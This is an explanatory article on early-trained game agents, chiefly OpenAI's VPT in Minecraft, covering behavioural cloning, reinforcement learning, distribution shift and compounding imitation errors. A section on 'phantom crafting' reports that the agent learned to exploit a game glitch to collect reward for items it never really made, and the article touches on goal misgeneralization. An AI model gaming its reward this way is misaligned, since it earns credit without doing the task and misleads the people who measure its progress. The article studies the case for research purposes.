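# Agents at an early stage of training: what they do in familiar environments and how far it carries beyond them

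## What is a proto-agent, and when is it outside its training distribution?

Minecraft is a video game set in a world of cubes. AI researchers have spent years training agents to play it. These agents are neural networks that take in the picture on the screen and choose which keys to press. VPT, one of the best documented, learned first from videos of people playing and then from practice. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes VPT's behaviour as very consistent. In each newly generated world, the agent goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts making tools.

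The agent chops the tree even though no earlier world contained that exact one. But suppose a villager in brown clothes is standing motionless under a clump of leaves, where a trunk would be, or the agent starts with an iron pickaxe, facing a tree and a block of diamond ore. A long record of chopped trees isn't enough to predict what the agent will do next, because many rules for choosing actions would have produced the same record, and those rules would lead to different actions in these situations.

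A proto-agent is a model that early training has taught to act roughly as desired in environments like its training data. The term is a descriptive label with no standard technical definition, and other writers use it differently. IBM's *The evolution of AI agents* applies it to the expert systems of the 1970s, whose knowledge human specialists had to enter by hand. The meaning of "agent" itself varies between research fields, as *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) argues. The definition used here describes only how a model behaves, not what it learned that makes it behave well. It also applies only relative to some set of environments, so one network can be a proto-agent for Minecraft and useless in a racing game.

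### How early training works

A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. VPT's policy assigns a probability to each available action and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same scene can lead to different actions on different runs.

The usual first stage is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Write o₁, …, oₜ for the frames up to moment t and aₜ for what the player did then. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

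Σₜ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

If the player pressed the attack button and the policy had given that press a probability of 0.5, the moment adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.99, it adds 0.01. The formula doesn't measure how many logs the player collected or how well they played, so the policy improves by this measure whenever it gets better at predicting what people do.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount for delay. A common discount multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step before it arrives. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) sets γ at 0.997, so a reward a thousand steps away counts about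 5% as much as an immediate one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, on narrower data or on a specific reward. It starts from a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and meant to be adapted to narrower tasks. So the common order is broad imitation, sometimes narrower imitation, then RL.

Training starts with imitation mostly because RL needs an agent that already earns some rewards. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out that collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even for a player who already faces the tree. A beginner that attacks at random half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, about one in a billion billion. RL can only strengthen what the agent sometimes does, and this beginner would almost certainly never get a log to learn from.

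Newer systems keep this outline but vary the stages. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train a network to predict how the game's picture changes after each action, then clone the players' actions, and finally run RL inside the predicted game, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the behaviour it copied. *ZETA* (2026), a recent agent for a big-budget commercial game, first learns to predict controls from recorded play, then learns from annotated recordings when to continue a plan and when to request a new one. One exception to this order is Dreamer, the algorithm in the paper by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by RL from scratch, with no human data. It can still count as a proto-agent, since the definition doesn't depend on the method used for early training.

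### Minecraft for someone who has never played it

The player sees the world in the first person and can break blocks, pick them up and place them elsewhere. The game has no set goal. In survival mode, the mode relevant to these agents, the player starts with nothing, gathers materials, makes tools from them and tries to survive the monsters that appear in the dark.

The game generates each world from a single number, the seed. The terrain is practically endless, with forests, deserts, oceans, caves and the occasional village. The same seed always produces the same starting world. Researchers can easily create test environments that no player has seen by using new seeds.

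Tools must be obtained in a strict order, because each material can be mined only with a tool of the right grade. *VistaWise* (2025) lists the steps up to the diamond, and *SoMi-ToM* (2025) gives quantities for the early steps.

| Item | How the player gets it | What the player needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree for about three seconds | Bare hands will do |
| Planks | One log makes four | Log |
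| Crafting table | Four planks | Planks |
| Sticks | Two planks make four | Planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks and two sticks | Crafting table |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone | Wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | Three cobblestones and two sticks | Crafting table |
| Iron ingot | Mine iron ore underground, then smelt it with fuel | Stone pickaxe, and a furnace made of cobblestone |
| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingots and sticks | Crafting table |
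| Diamond | Mine diamond ore deep underground | Iron pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | Diamonds and sticks | Crafting table |

Three logs provide enough wood for every item in the table down to the stone pickaxe, but time is the harder constraint. VPT plays with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and must choose an action 20 times a second. To craft an item, it has to open a menu and drag items into the right slots with the cursor. Baker and colleagues timed proficient human players: a median of 50 seconds (about 970 actions) to get a crafting table, 2.3 minutes to get stone tools, and more than 20 minutes (about 24,000 actions) to get diamond tools. An agent can therefore be competent for thousands of actions and still be far from getting a diamond. The last item in the table that an agent obtains shows roughly how far its competence extends.

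### Training distribution and generalisation gap

An agent's training distribution is the range of situations from which its training data or episodes came, together with how often each situation occurs. The frequencies matter as much as the range. Videos of beginners' first minutes contain a lot of tree-chopping and very little diamond mining, so both activities are inside the distribution, but the policy has far more practice at tree-chopping. Nearly everything an agent meets is new at the level of pixels, so it is more useful to compare the processes that produce the situations.

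Researchers formalize this with a "context" c, which stands for whatever stays fixed during an episode, such as the seed or the strength of gravity. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses p_train(c) for the distribution of contexts in training and p_eval(c) for the distribution in testing. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no further training on the test contexts.

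The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training situations and on comparable situations kept out of training. For a policy π whose average score is R, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as

gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

Suppose an agent trains on 200 Minecraft worlds and gets a log within the first minute in 90% of its attempts there. In another 200 worlds held out of training, it succeeds in 60% of attempts, so the gap is 30 percentage points. A second agent scores 55% and 50%, so its gap is only 5 points, but it still does worse than the first agent in new worlds. An agent that presses keys at random scores about zero in both and has no gap at all. The gap can also shrink or turn negative just because the test worlds are easier, for example if they are mostly forest while the training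 worlds were half desert. For reasons like these, the survey recommends reading the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it.

### Five kinds of shift

An environment is out of distribution when it differs from the training data in some specified way. The differences that matter for game agents, from the smallest change in setting to the largest, are a new map from the same generator, an unusual arrangement of familiar objects, a new task in the same game, a new game with similar controls, and different rules or controls.

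With a new map, only the seed and perhaps the starting point change. *OpenHA* (2025) draws new seeds and starting points for each test of its Minecraft agents and describes the resulting environments as out-of-distribution. This uses the term loosely, because if the training worlds came from the same generator, the test worlds are fresh draws from the same distribution. According to the survey, holding out some seeds while training on all the others "does not test for zero-shot generalisation beyond avoiding memorising". Memorising is still a risk, since an agent that always trains on one map can learn the way to one particular tree. Scientific American reported that Dreamer's developers reset the game every 30 minutes to stop the agent getting used to a single configuration. *WISE* (2026) evaluates its agent only on fixed maps and leaves other seeds, terrains and tasks to future work.

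The motionless villager under the leaves is an unusual arrangement of familiar objects. Minecraft is full of villagers, leaves and brown vertical objects, but villagers normally walk about. The survey gives a clearer example from simulated physics. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over that range while friction stays at 1. The test then sets both to 0.5, a combination that never occurred in training, although each value did. In Minecraft, the line between this kind of shift and a new map is blurry, since the map generator will very rarely produce an odd scene too. The scene counts as a shift because it had almost no weight in the training distribution.

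A new task keeps the environment the same but changes what counts as success, such as building a house instead of obtaining a diamond pickaxe. A policy whose only input is the screen cannot detect this change. The survey notes that when the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the current goal. An agent that fails a new task may therefore lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be unable to connect the instruction to it.

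Another first-person game might keep the mouse for looking around and the same keys for walking, but change everything on the screen and what most actions do. An agent's movement habits could plausibly carry over, but a habit of attacking brown columns would be useless or even harmful.

Different rules can be harder to handle than a different game, because the scene looks familiar but the old response is wrong. *Mars* (2024) builds worlds in a simple Minecraft-like game and changes which actions produce which results. In one of them, a tree yields stone, and only to a player with an iron pickaxe, while ordinary stone yields diamonds to bare hands. VPT's opening routine would get nothing there. Changed controls are a more basic problem, because a policy that outputs mouse movements and key presses can't operate *ZETA*'s gamepad at all until somebody translates its outputs or retrains it. The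 survey's formal framework lets the starting state, the picture, the rules and the reward vary, but it assumes a fixed set of actions, so it doesn't cover this case.

This order reflects how much of the setting changes, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. An agent might cope with unfamiliar scenery but fail in a familiar environment because one object is out of place. The size of each kind of change also matters. A friction of 0.7 is within the range in the survey's example and 0.2 is outside it, but both would count as changed physics for an agent trained only at 1.

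The term "out of distribution" is therefore not very informative on its own. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses it for any case in which an aspect of the environment changes at test time. That definition covers both a new map seed and a world where trees give stone. Success on a new map is weak evidence of success under new rules, because each shift removes something different that the agent could rely on. A new map makes remembered routes useless, an odd arrangement separates objects that usually appear together, and new rules change the results that actions had in training. Whether a scene is out of distribution also depends on the training data. If VPT's makers had filled its training worlds with motionless villagers under leaves, that scene would be ordinary.

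Seeds make the problem worse because one number sets the terrain, the climate and the distance to the nearest tree together. When scores fall on new seeds, a researcher can't tell which of these caused the drop. The survey recommends building environments that combine random generation with settings an experimenter can control, and stating which kind of challenge a test poses.

Even when we know exactly how a new environment differs from training, an agent can fail there in two ways, and we can't tell them apart from a low score alone. In a capability failure, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization, the agent loses its skill in the new setting and does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skill and competently pursues something its developers did not intend.

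## What can a Minecraft agent do after learning from videos of people playing?

To tell whether an agent has lost a skill or is pursuing the wrong goal, we need to know what it could do to begin with. VPT's abilities are unusually well documented. OpenAI built the agent in 2022 and released its code, its trained weights and the human play it had recorded, and Baker and colleagues tested the agent after each stage of training. Newer agents now outperform VPT, but its scores still show which stage added which ability.

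### From web videos to a policy

Behavioural cloning requires a record of the player's actions at each moment, which videos on the web don't include. A video might show a player chopping a log from a tree, but not which button they held or how far they moved the mouse. Baker and colleagues estimated that recording enough play with these inputs would have cost millions of dollars, so they recorded a small amount and used it to fill in the missing actions in the web videos.

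The recordings came from contractors paid $20 an hour to play survival mode as they normally would while a program logged their key presses and mouse movements. The team used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action behind each frame of a video. The task is fairly easy because the model sees later frames as well as earlier ones. For example, if the view swings left in the next frame, the player moved the mouse left. On recordings it hadn't been trained on, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

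The cloned policy's task is harder than the inverse dynamics model's because it must predict the player's next action without seeing the result. When the team trained both kinds of model on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model used the data about a hundred times more efficiently. It probably didn't need all 1,962 hours of recordings. In a smaller test, policies cloned from the actions it predicted stopped improving once it was trained on about 100 hours, which would have cost about $2,000. When it was trained on less than 10 hours, the policies crafted nothing.

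For the main data, the team searched for videos with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours. They cut segments that came from other game modes or had a logo or the player's face over the picture, which left about 70,000 hours, or eight years of non-stop play. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with a predicted action. The VPT foundation model, a policy with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), then learned to predict those labels. Training took 30 epochs, or passes through the data, and lasted nine days on 720 graphics processors.

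Researchers call the sum that behavioural cloning makes as small as possible the loss. VPT's loss is the usual one, −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) added up over all frames, except for where the actions come from:

aₜ ~ p_IDM(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

Here T stands for the last frame of the video and p_IDM for the inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from both earlier and later frames. The policy learns to predict that action from only the frames so far. It therefore copies estimates of what people did, so if the inverse dynamics model mislabels a jump as a step, the policy learns to step.

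An early problem showed that a policy can fit its data and still not act like a player. People press nothing in 35% of frames, because they are waiting, thinking or away from the keyboard. Early versions of the policy often pressed nothing more than 95% of the time, so the team deleted idle frames from the data.

The other problem came from treating each key as a separate choice. Suppose that in some situation half of all players walk forward and attack, and the other half step left and drop what they are holding. A policy that decides on each key separately can do no better than give each of the four keys a 50% probability. It will then sometimes walk forward while dropping what it is holding, or press nothing, though no player did either. The team had the final policy choose among 8,641 combinations of keys and then choose where to move the mouse. In tests, the version with separate keys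 collected and crafted about as much, but it often sat idle, even though all idle frames had been removed from its training data.

### What the foundation model did without further training

Baker and colleagues ran the foundation model in 2,500 hour-long survival games, with no further training and no instructions. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks, made sticks and occasionally made a crafting table from the planks. It also swam, hunted and ate animals, fought zombies at night, made dye from flowers and took items from village chests. It had even learned pillar jumping, in which a player climbs by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot. The agent learned all of this by imitating players, without being rewarded for any of it.

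The policy got no further along the chain of tools than the crafting table, however, and made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Part of the difference may come from its training videos, which showed players at every stage of the game, including some who already had a house and full chests, whereas the policy always started the test with nothing. The team could identify only about 3,000 of the 70,000 hours of video as coming from the opening minutes of a new world.

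The agent's only input was the screen, so it also couldn't be told to make a crafting table. The team tried to change this by training a version on the captions of videos in which players talk as they play. This version was weakly steerable. It walked farther when given the text "I'm going to explore", and it gathered more wood or seeds when the text mentioned them. Text about building a house had no visible effect. When the agent had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the text asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway, following what most players do at that point instead of the text.

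### A loss that rose while the play held steady

During training, the team measured the foundation model's loss on held-out web videos and on the contractors' recordings, which it hadn't trained on either. The loss on web videos kept falling, but the loss on the contractors' play began to rise after seven epochs. The model's scores in the game didn't drop, although such a rise would normally be a sign that it was getting worse at Minecraft outside its own data. The amounts it collected and crafted levelled off about a third of the way through training and stayed there. Copies of the model saved later in training responded better to fine-tuning than copies saved earlier.

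To look for an explanation, Baker and colleagues compared models of three sizes in an appendix to their paper. The smallest, with 71 million parameters, had the highest loss on web videos but the lowest on the contractors' play. It also played best and made a few wooden tools, which the half-billion-parameter model never did. After the team fine-tuned all three on recordings of contractors building houses, the order reversed and the largest model played best.

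The suggested explanation is that a larger network may adapt more closely to the look of web video, and so lose more when the look changes. The contractors' recordings and the test games came from the same game software, whose picture may differ slightly from video taken off the web. Under this explanation, a little fine-tuning on images from that software corrects the problem, and the larger network can then benefit from its better knowledge of the game. In support of this, after a few steps of fine-tuning on the house recordings, all three models improved on a separate set of contractor recordings, and the largest now had the lowest loss.

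If this is right, VPT faced a distribution shift that a human player would hardly notice, since the game was the same and only the picture differed a little. But this explains the comparison between sizes better than it explains the original puzzle. If long training made the model worse at interpreting the test game's picture, its play there should have declined, but it only levelled off. Perhaps the model's growing knowledge of the game compensated.

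The loss may also have partly measured the policy's confidence. Suppose the policy first gives a player's unusual action a probability of 0.1 and later a probability of 0.01. The loss for that frame rises from 2.3 to 4.6, but in both cases the agent would nearly always have done something else. Nobody tested this. Baker and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive, and the comparison is weaker because the two smaller models trained for 15 epochs and the largest for 30.

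Whatever the cause, the loss was a poor guide to how well VPT played, and the team reports that this slowed the project down. A loss on recorded play only measures how well the policy predicts the next action in situations that a person created. When the policy plays the game itself, it has to continue from the results of its own mistakes, so the team had to run VPT in the game to find out how well it played.

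### Copying a narrower set of players

Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the foundation model with more behavioural cloning on narrower data. They did this in two separate ways, both aimed at the first minutes of a new game.

One dataset consisted of the 3,000 hours of opening minutes already mentioned, which the team found by searching video descriptions for phrases such as "new world" and "let's play episode 1". These clips were part of the original 70,000 hours, so the foundation model had already trained on them 30 times. After two more passes over these clips alone, the agent collected 4.3 times as many logs as the foundation model and made 6.1 times as many planks and 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but it showed no new skills. The extra training used no new footage and only increased the share of training spent on the opening of the game.

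For the other dataset, contractors recorded about 420 hours of new play in which they had ten minutes to build a basic house out of wood, sand and dirt, using nothing better than stone tools. Many of them spent about the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, so the recordings contained many examples of early tool-making. The agent trained to copy these recordings collected 7 times as many logs as the foundation model and made 59 times as many planks and 213 times as many crafting tables. It also made wooden and stone tools, which the foundation model had never done.

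If the figure of 213 is relative to the earlier 0.19 per hour, the agent was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, several times the contractors' rate and far more than any player needs. Item counts are a better measure of how often an agent carries out a routine than of whether it is making progress. For the house, OpenAI reports only that the agent sometimes built a rudimentary shelter.

Broad pretraining still mattered. The team trained a series of foundation models on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play. Without fine-tuning, only models trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After fine-tuning on the house recordings, only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools, but it was also seven times larger than the others, so the extra data may not be the reason. In a cleaner comparison, the fine-tuned foundation model did far better than a new network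 trained on the house recordings alone.

### Reinforcement learning towards a diamond pickaxe

In the last stage, the team used RL to train agents to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world, less than half the time a proficient player usually needs. A reward for the pickaxe alone would have come too rarely to learn from, so the agent also earned points for each item on the way. A crafting table was worth 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. Items that players need in bulk were worth a fraction of a point each, such as 1/8 per log for up to eight logs. The points available up to and including the iron pickaxe total 24.

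Baker and colleagues compared different starting points for RL, using a 248-million-parameter version of VPT to save computing power. The main run lasted about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or about 27 years of play, and took six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs. The "early-game model" in the table is the one they had fine-tuned on the opening minutes of games, and the penalty is a term that discourages the agent from moving away from its starting policy.

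| Starting point | Penalty for moving away from it | Average reward reached | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | No | Almost none | An occasional stick from breaking leaves |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and a furnace |
| Early-game model | No | At most 4 from the items it learned to get | Logs, planks, sticks and a crafting table |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

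The agent with random parameters never learned to collect logs reliably. RL starting from the foundation model got much further, but it got stuck at smelting iron ore into ingots. The team thought this was because the foundation model almost never smelted anything, even when it had the materials, so RL had almost no successes to reinforce.

Starting from the early-game model, the agent got an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and at least one diamond in almost 20%. Contractors with the same goal got an iron pickaxe in 57% of their games, diamonds in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. Contractors who found diamonds usually went on to make a diamond pickaxe, but the agent did so only about one time in eight.

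RL also led the agent to play differently from how its designers expected people to play. It learned efficient patterns for searching a mine and went back for crafting tables it had put down earlier. When it moved on to iron tools, it burned its old wooden pickaxes as fuel. The designers rewarded it for coal and torches because they thought both would help, but it rarely burned the coal or placed the torches.

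Each of these results comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. The gaps between the rows of the table are probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could well be different in another run.

### The penalty against forgetting

The agent without the penalty, in the third row, started from the same model as the most successful agent and had the same rewards, but it stopped improving after about 100,000 games. RL had made it better at getting the four items that the early-game model could already get, but hadn't taught it to get any others.

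Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one thing erases skills that a network learned earlier. The foundation model was trained on videos of thousands of players using a furnace, so it may have had a latent skill for smelting iron, even though it never got far enough to show it. RL begins by rewarding logs and planks, and each update changes the whole network. By the time the agent handles wood well enough to need a pickaxe, its small tendency to make one may have vanished because nothing rewarded it in the meantime.

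The penalty protects these tendencies by measuring how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old policy's:

penalty = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ) = ρ · Σₐ π_pt(a) · log [π_pt(a) / π_θ(a)]

Here π_pt is the starting policy, which stays fixed, π_θ is the policy in training, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose that in some situation the starting policy opens a furnace 10% of the time and otherwise does something else. If the new policy does the same, the divergence is zero. If the new policy opens the furnace only 0.1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. So the penalty is largest when the new policy drops something that people sometimes do, which is the change the team wanted to prevent.

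The penalty also changes how the agent explores. RL often includes a bonus for acting randomly, to keep the agent trying new things. But random key presses make no progress in Minecraft, as the agent with random parameters showed. When the penalty replaces the bonus, an agent with no reason to prefer one action over another does what a person might do.

If the penalty was too strong, the agent couldn't pursue the reward properly, but if it was too weak, the skills disappeared. The team started the penalty's strength, ρ, at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every round of training, which brings it down to about 0.03 after 4,000 rounds. The agent therefore stayed close to human habits at first and gradually became free to depart from them.

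The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Without the penalty, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs at the normal learning rate (the size of each update), so the team tried five rates and used the best, which was much lower. The team also inferred that the agent had lost its skills from its failure to progress, without testing for them directly. Still, the two agents performed so differently that the penalty, or something it made possible, clearly mattered a great deal.

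The most capable model available before RL had copied house-builders and could already make stone tools. In a preliminary comparison, RL from this model got more reward at first, but after about 800,000 games, RL from the weaker early-game model overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. The team therefore chose the early-game model for the main run. They don't explain why it overtook the other model. The house-builders had been told to use nothing better than stone tools, so copying them may have weakened whatever the model had learned about iron, but no experiment tested this.

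### Phantom crafting

Rewarding the agent for each item along the way could encourage shortcuts that made the next item harder to get. For example, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to make a wooden pickaxe and dig straight down, leaving the crafting table on the surface. But the next item, a stone pickaxe, requires a crafting table. Human players tend to think ahead and take the table with them, and starting from their habits often helped VPT avoid this kind of problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, describes one such problem that the copied habits did not prevent.

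When a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book, the game lays out the ingredients in a crafting grid. If the player closes the inventory before the grid fills up, the item can appear in the inventory without having been crafted. The game uses up no materials and records no crafting, and the player can't do anything with the item. *You can duplicate items and create "ghost" items*, a report on the bug tracker of the game's developer, Mojang, describes a similar glitch that a player could trigger by switching back and forth between the recipes for planks and a crafting table. It may not be the same fault, but it suggests that human players could run into such glitches too.

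VPT's reward function counted the phantom item as one the agent had obtained and gave the agent the points. During RL from the foundation model, the agent learned to produce phantom items because training strengthened behaviour that earned points. It got the point for a crafting table without having one, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or anything that comes after it.

Even under the flawed reward, a phantom table was the worse choice in the long run, because it earns 1 point while a real one makes many more points possible. But an agent that seldom gets any further gains little from a real table. Suppose it goes on to make a wooden pickaxe, worth another point, in only 5% of the games in which it has a real table. VPT's RL discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per action, and proficient players need about 420 actions to get from the table to the pickaxe, so the chance of a pickaxe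 adds only 0.05 × 0.66, or about 0.03 points, to the value of a real table. The glitch then earns more if it works even 4% more often than proper crafting. For an agent that goes on to make the pickaxe 80% of the time, that chance adds about 0.53 points, and the glitch would have to work more than 1.5 times as often as proper crafting.

This toy calculation leaves out everything after the wooden pickaxe, but it agrees with the explanation that Dharna and colleagues report for why the problem did not appear when RL began from the early-game model. The last stage of that model's cloning used the minutes in which players make real tables and tools, so it was better at proper crafting from the start and less likely to come to rely on the glitch. Once an agent regularly reaches the more valuable items, using the glitch loses more reward than it gains, so even if the agent rediscovers it by chance,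 training should discourage it again.

The agent was still in the environment where it trained and was doing what it was rewarded for, so the mistake was in the reward and the episode isn't a case of goal misgeneralisation. It is less certain how much the mistake held the agent back. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason RL from the foundation model failed to learn even the steps leading up to a pickaxe. But the 2022 paper describes a run from the foundation model that got as far as iron ore and furnaces. Iron ore can't be crafted, and mining it takes a stone pickaxe, so the agent in that run must have had working tools. The two accounts may describe different runs, or the later one may exaggerate how early the agent got stuck.

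They also give different reasons for the failure. The 2022 paper attributes it to the low chance that the foundation model would smelt iron. Both explanations could be true at different points in training. The glitch is well described, but how much it contributed to the failure is a guess. The obvious test would be to repeat the run with a reward that counts only items the agent really made.

On either account, the starting model made the difference. Both agents had the same game, rewards and available glitch, and the same kind of penalty, but one got stuck before it could smelt iron while the other went on to make diamond pickaxes. Their starting models differed only by two extra passes over footage of the game's opening minutes, which both models had already been trained on.

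## Why does copying that fits the data go wrong in the agent's own play?

Before VPT, Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020) had already found that the loss on recorded play is a poor guide to how well an agent plays Minecraft. In *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*, they trained an agent to imitate people who were trying to make an iron pickaxe. The loss on held-out recordings rose during training, yet the agent earned more reward in the game. Its best version made a stone pickaxe in 82% of games. When it failed, it had typically got stuck in a region without trees or buried itself underground without enough materials to continue. The team had kept only the recordings in which players reached their target, so the agent had probably seen few examples of getting out of such places.

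### Compounding errors

A small mistake by a cloned policy puts it in a situation that the demonstrators rarely reached. It was trained on fewer examples of such situations, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the demonstrations. Researchers call this compounding errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. In situations from the demonstrator's own play, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator on a fraction ε of steps. Then

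J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's.

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations and its usual error rate, ε, applies. The chance of a mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. In the worst case, a mistake brings the total cost to T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε. A network with the same error rate that labels T unrelated photographs would make only Tε mistakes on average, because a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph.

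If each of the roughly 970 actions on the way to a crafting table, or the 24,000 on the way to diamond tools, carries the same small chance p of an error that ruins the attempt, the chance of success is (1 − p) multiplied by itself once for each action:

| Chance of a fatal error per action | Success at a crafting table | Success at diamond tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 in 100,000 | Practically never |
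| 0.1% | 38% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 0.01% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 79% |

A policy that is right 99.9% of the time would look excellent on recorded play, but in this example it fails to get a crafting table in most games.

The table overstates the problem because most errors in Minecraft aren't fatal. An agent that looks past a tree can look back. Suppose 1% of its actions are errors, a rate that made failure almost certain in the table, but each error takes only five more actions to correct. The agent then makes about ten errors on the way to a crafting table and loses about 50 actions, or two and a half seconds.

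An agent has to know how to recover from its mistakes, and clean demonstrations don't teach this. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained agents for the team game Bleeding Edge to run to a jump pad, which launches the player on to the main island. One agent had copied only 300 runs that went straight to a pad. If it missed the pad, it hit the wall behind and kept running into it. Another had copied 9,875 hours of ordinary play before the same 300 runs, and it could turn round and go back to the pad. The researchers noticed this while watching the agents and didn't count how often it happened, but it is consistent with the overall failure rates, which were about 20% for the first agent and 10% for the second.

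### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to get the missing examples. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first clones the expert's play and then lets the resulting policy play. The expert labels the situations that the policy reached with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. For the best of the resulting policies, the bound is roughly

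J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 5, T = 970 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows about 5 steps' worth of extra cost. The bound for plain cloning allows 941, which is almost the whole task. If a mistake is fatal, however, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. An expert's advice is no use to an agent that has already fallen into lava.

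Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game, where the expert was a human, and in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. But it requires an expert to be available throughout training, and nobody could ask the players in VPT's web videos what they would have done in the agent's place.

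### When the loss need not grow with the length of the task

The quadratic bound was a large part of the case for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can avoid it. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is reward instead of cost, R is the highest total reward possible in one game, and n is the number of demonstrations. |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, so it measures how flexible the network is. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula.

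The result depends on four conditions. Training must use the log loss, as VPT's did. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. The same network must handle every step, so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn. Finally, the total reward must have a fixed maximum. A single reward for a crafting table meets this condition, but if the agent can earn a reward at every step, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task.

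This doesn't contradict the crafting-table example, which kept the chance of an error per action the same however long the task was. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of demonstrations the same, and longer demonstrations contain more actions to learn from. They prove an upper limit on the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a game. With the log loss, this limit depends on the number of demonstrations, not the length of the game, so errors per action must become rarer as games get longer. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the cloned policies fell no further behind the expert in longer tasks.

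Human play doesn't fit these conditions well. People act differently in the same situation, so halving the guaranteed limit on error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. A player may also act on something they remember from an hour ago, which a policy with a short memory can't reproduce.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested imitators that had less information than the demonstrator. The demonstrator controlled a simulated body and received its exact state, while the imitator received only the last three observations. As the tasks grew from 50 to 450 steps, the cloned policies fell further behind. Policies trained with DAgger did too, but less. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the network could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that the mismatch between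 imitator and demonstrator matters more than a shortage of data. The two teams' experiments may differ in other ways, but if Song and colleagues are right, recording more of the same play would not fully solve the problem for an agent like VPT.

Robots have an additional difficulty because their actions are continuous. A policy can press exactly the key the player pressed, but it can't match a motor setting to the last decimal. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the ratio of a simple, smooth policy's error in use to its error on demonstrations can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. The demonstrations may not show how the system responds to corrections, and a correction that steadies one system can destabilise another.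 Designers of game agents can often avoid this problem by dividing continuous controls into a few settings. The agents that Jelley and colleagues trained, for example, choose among 11 positions on each joystick axis.

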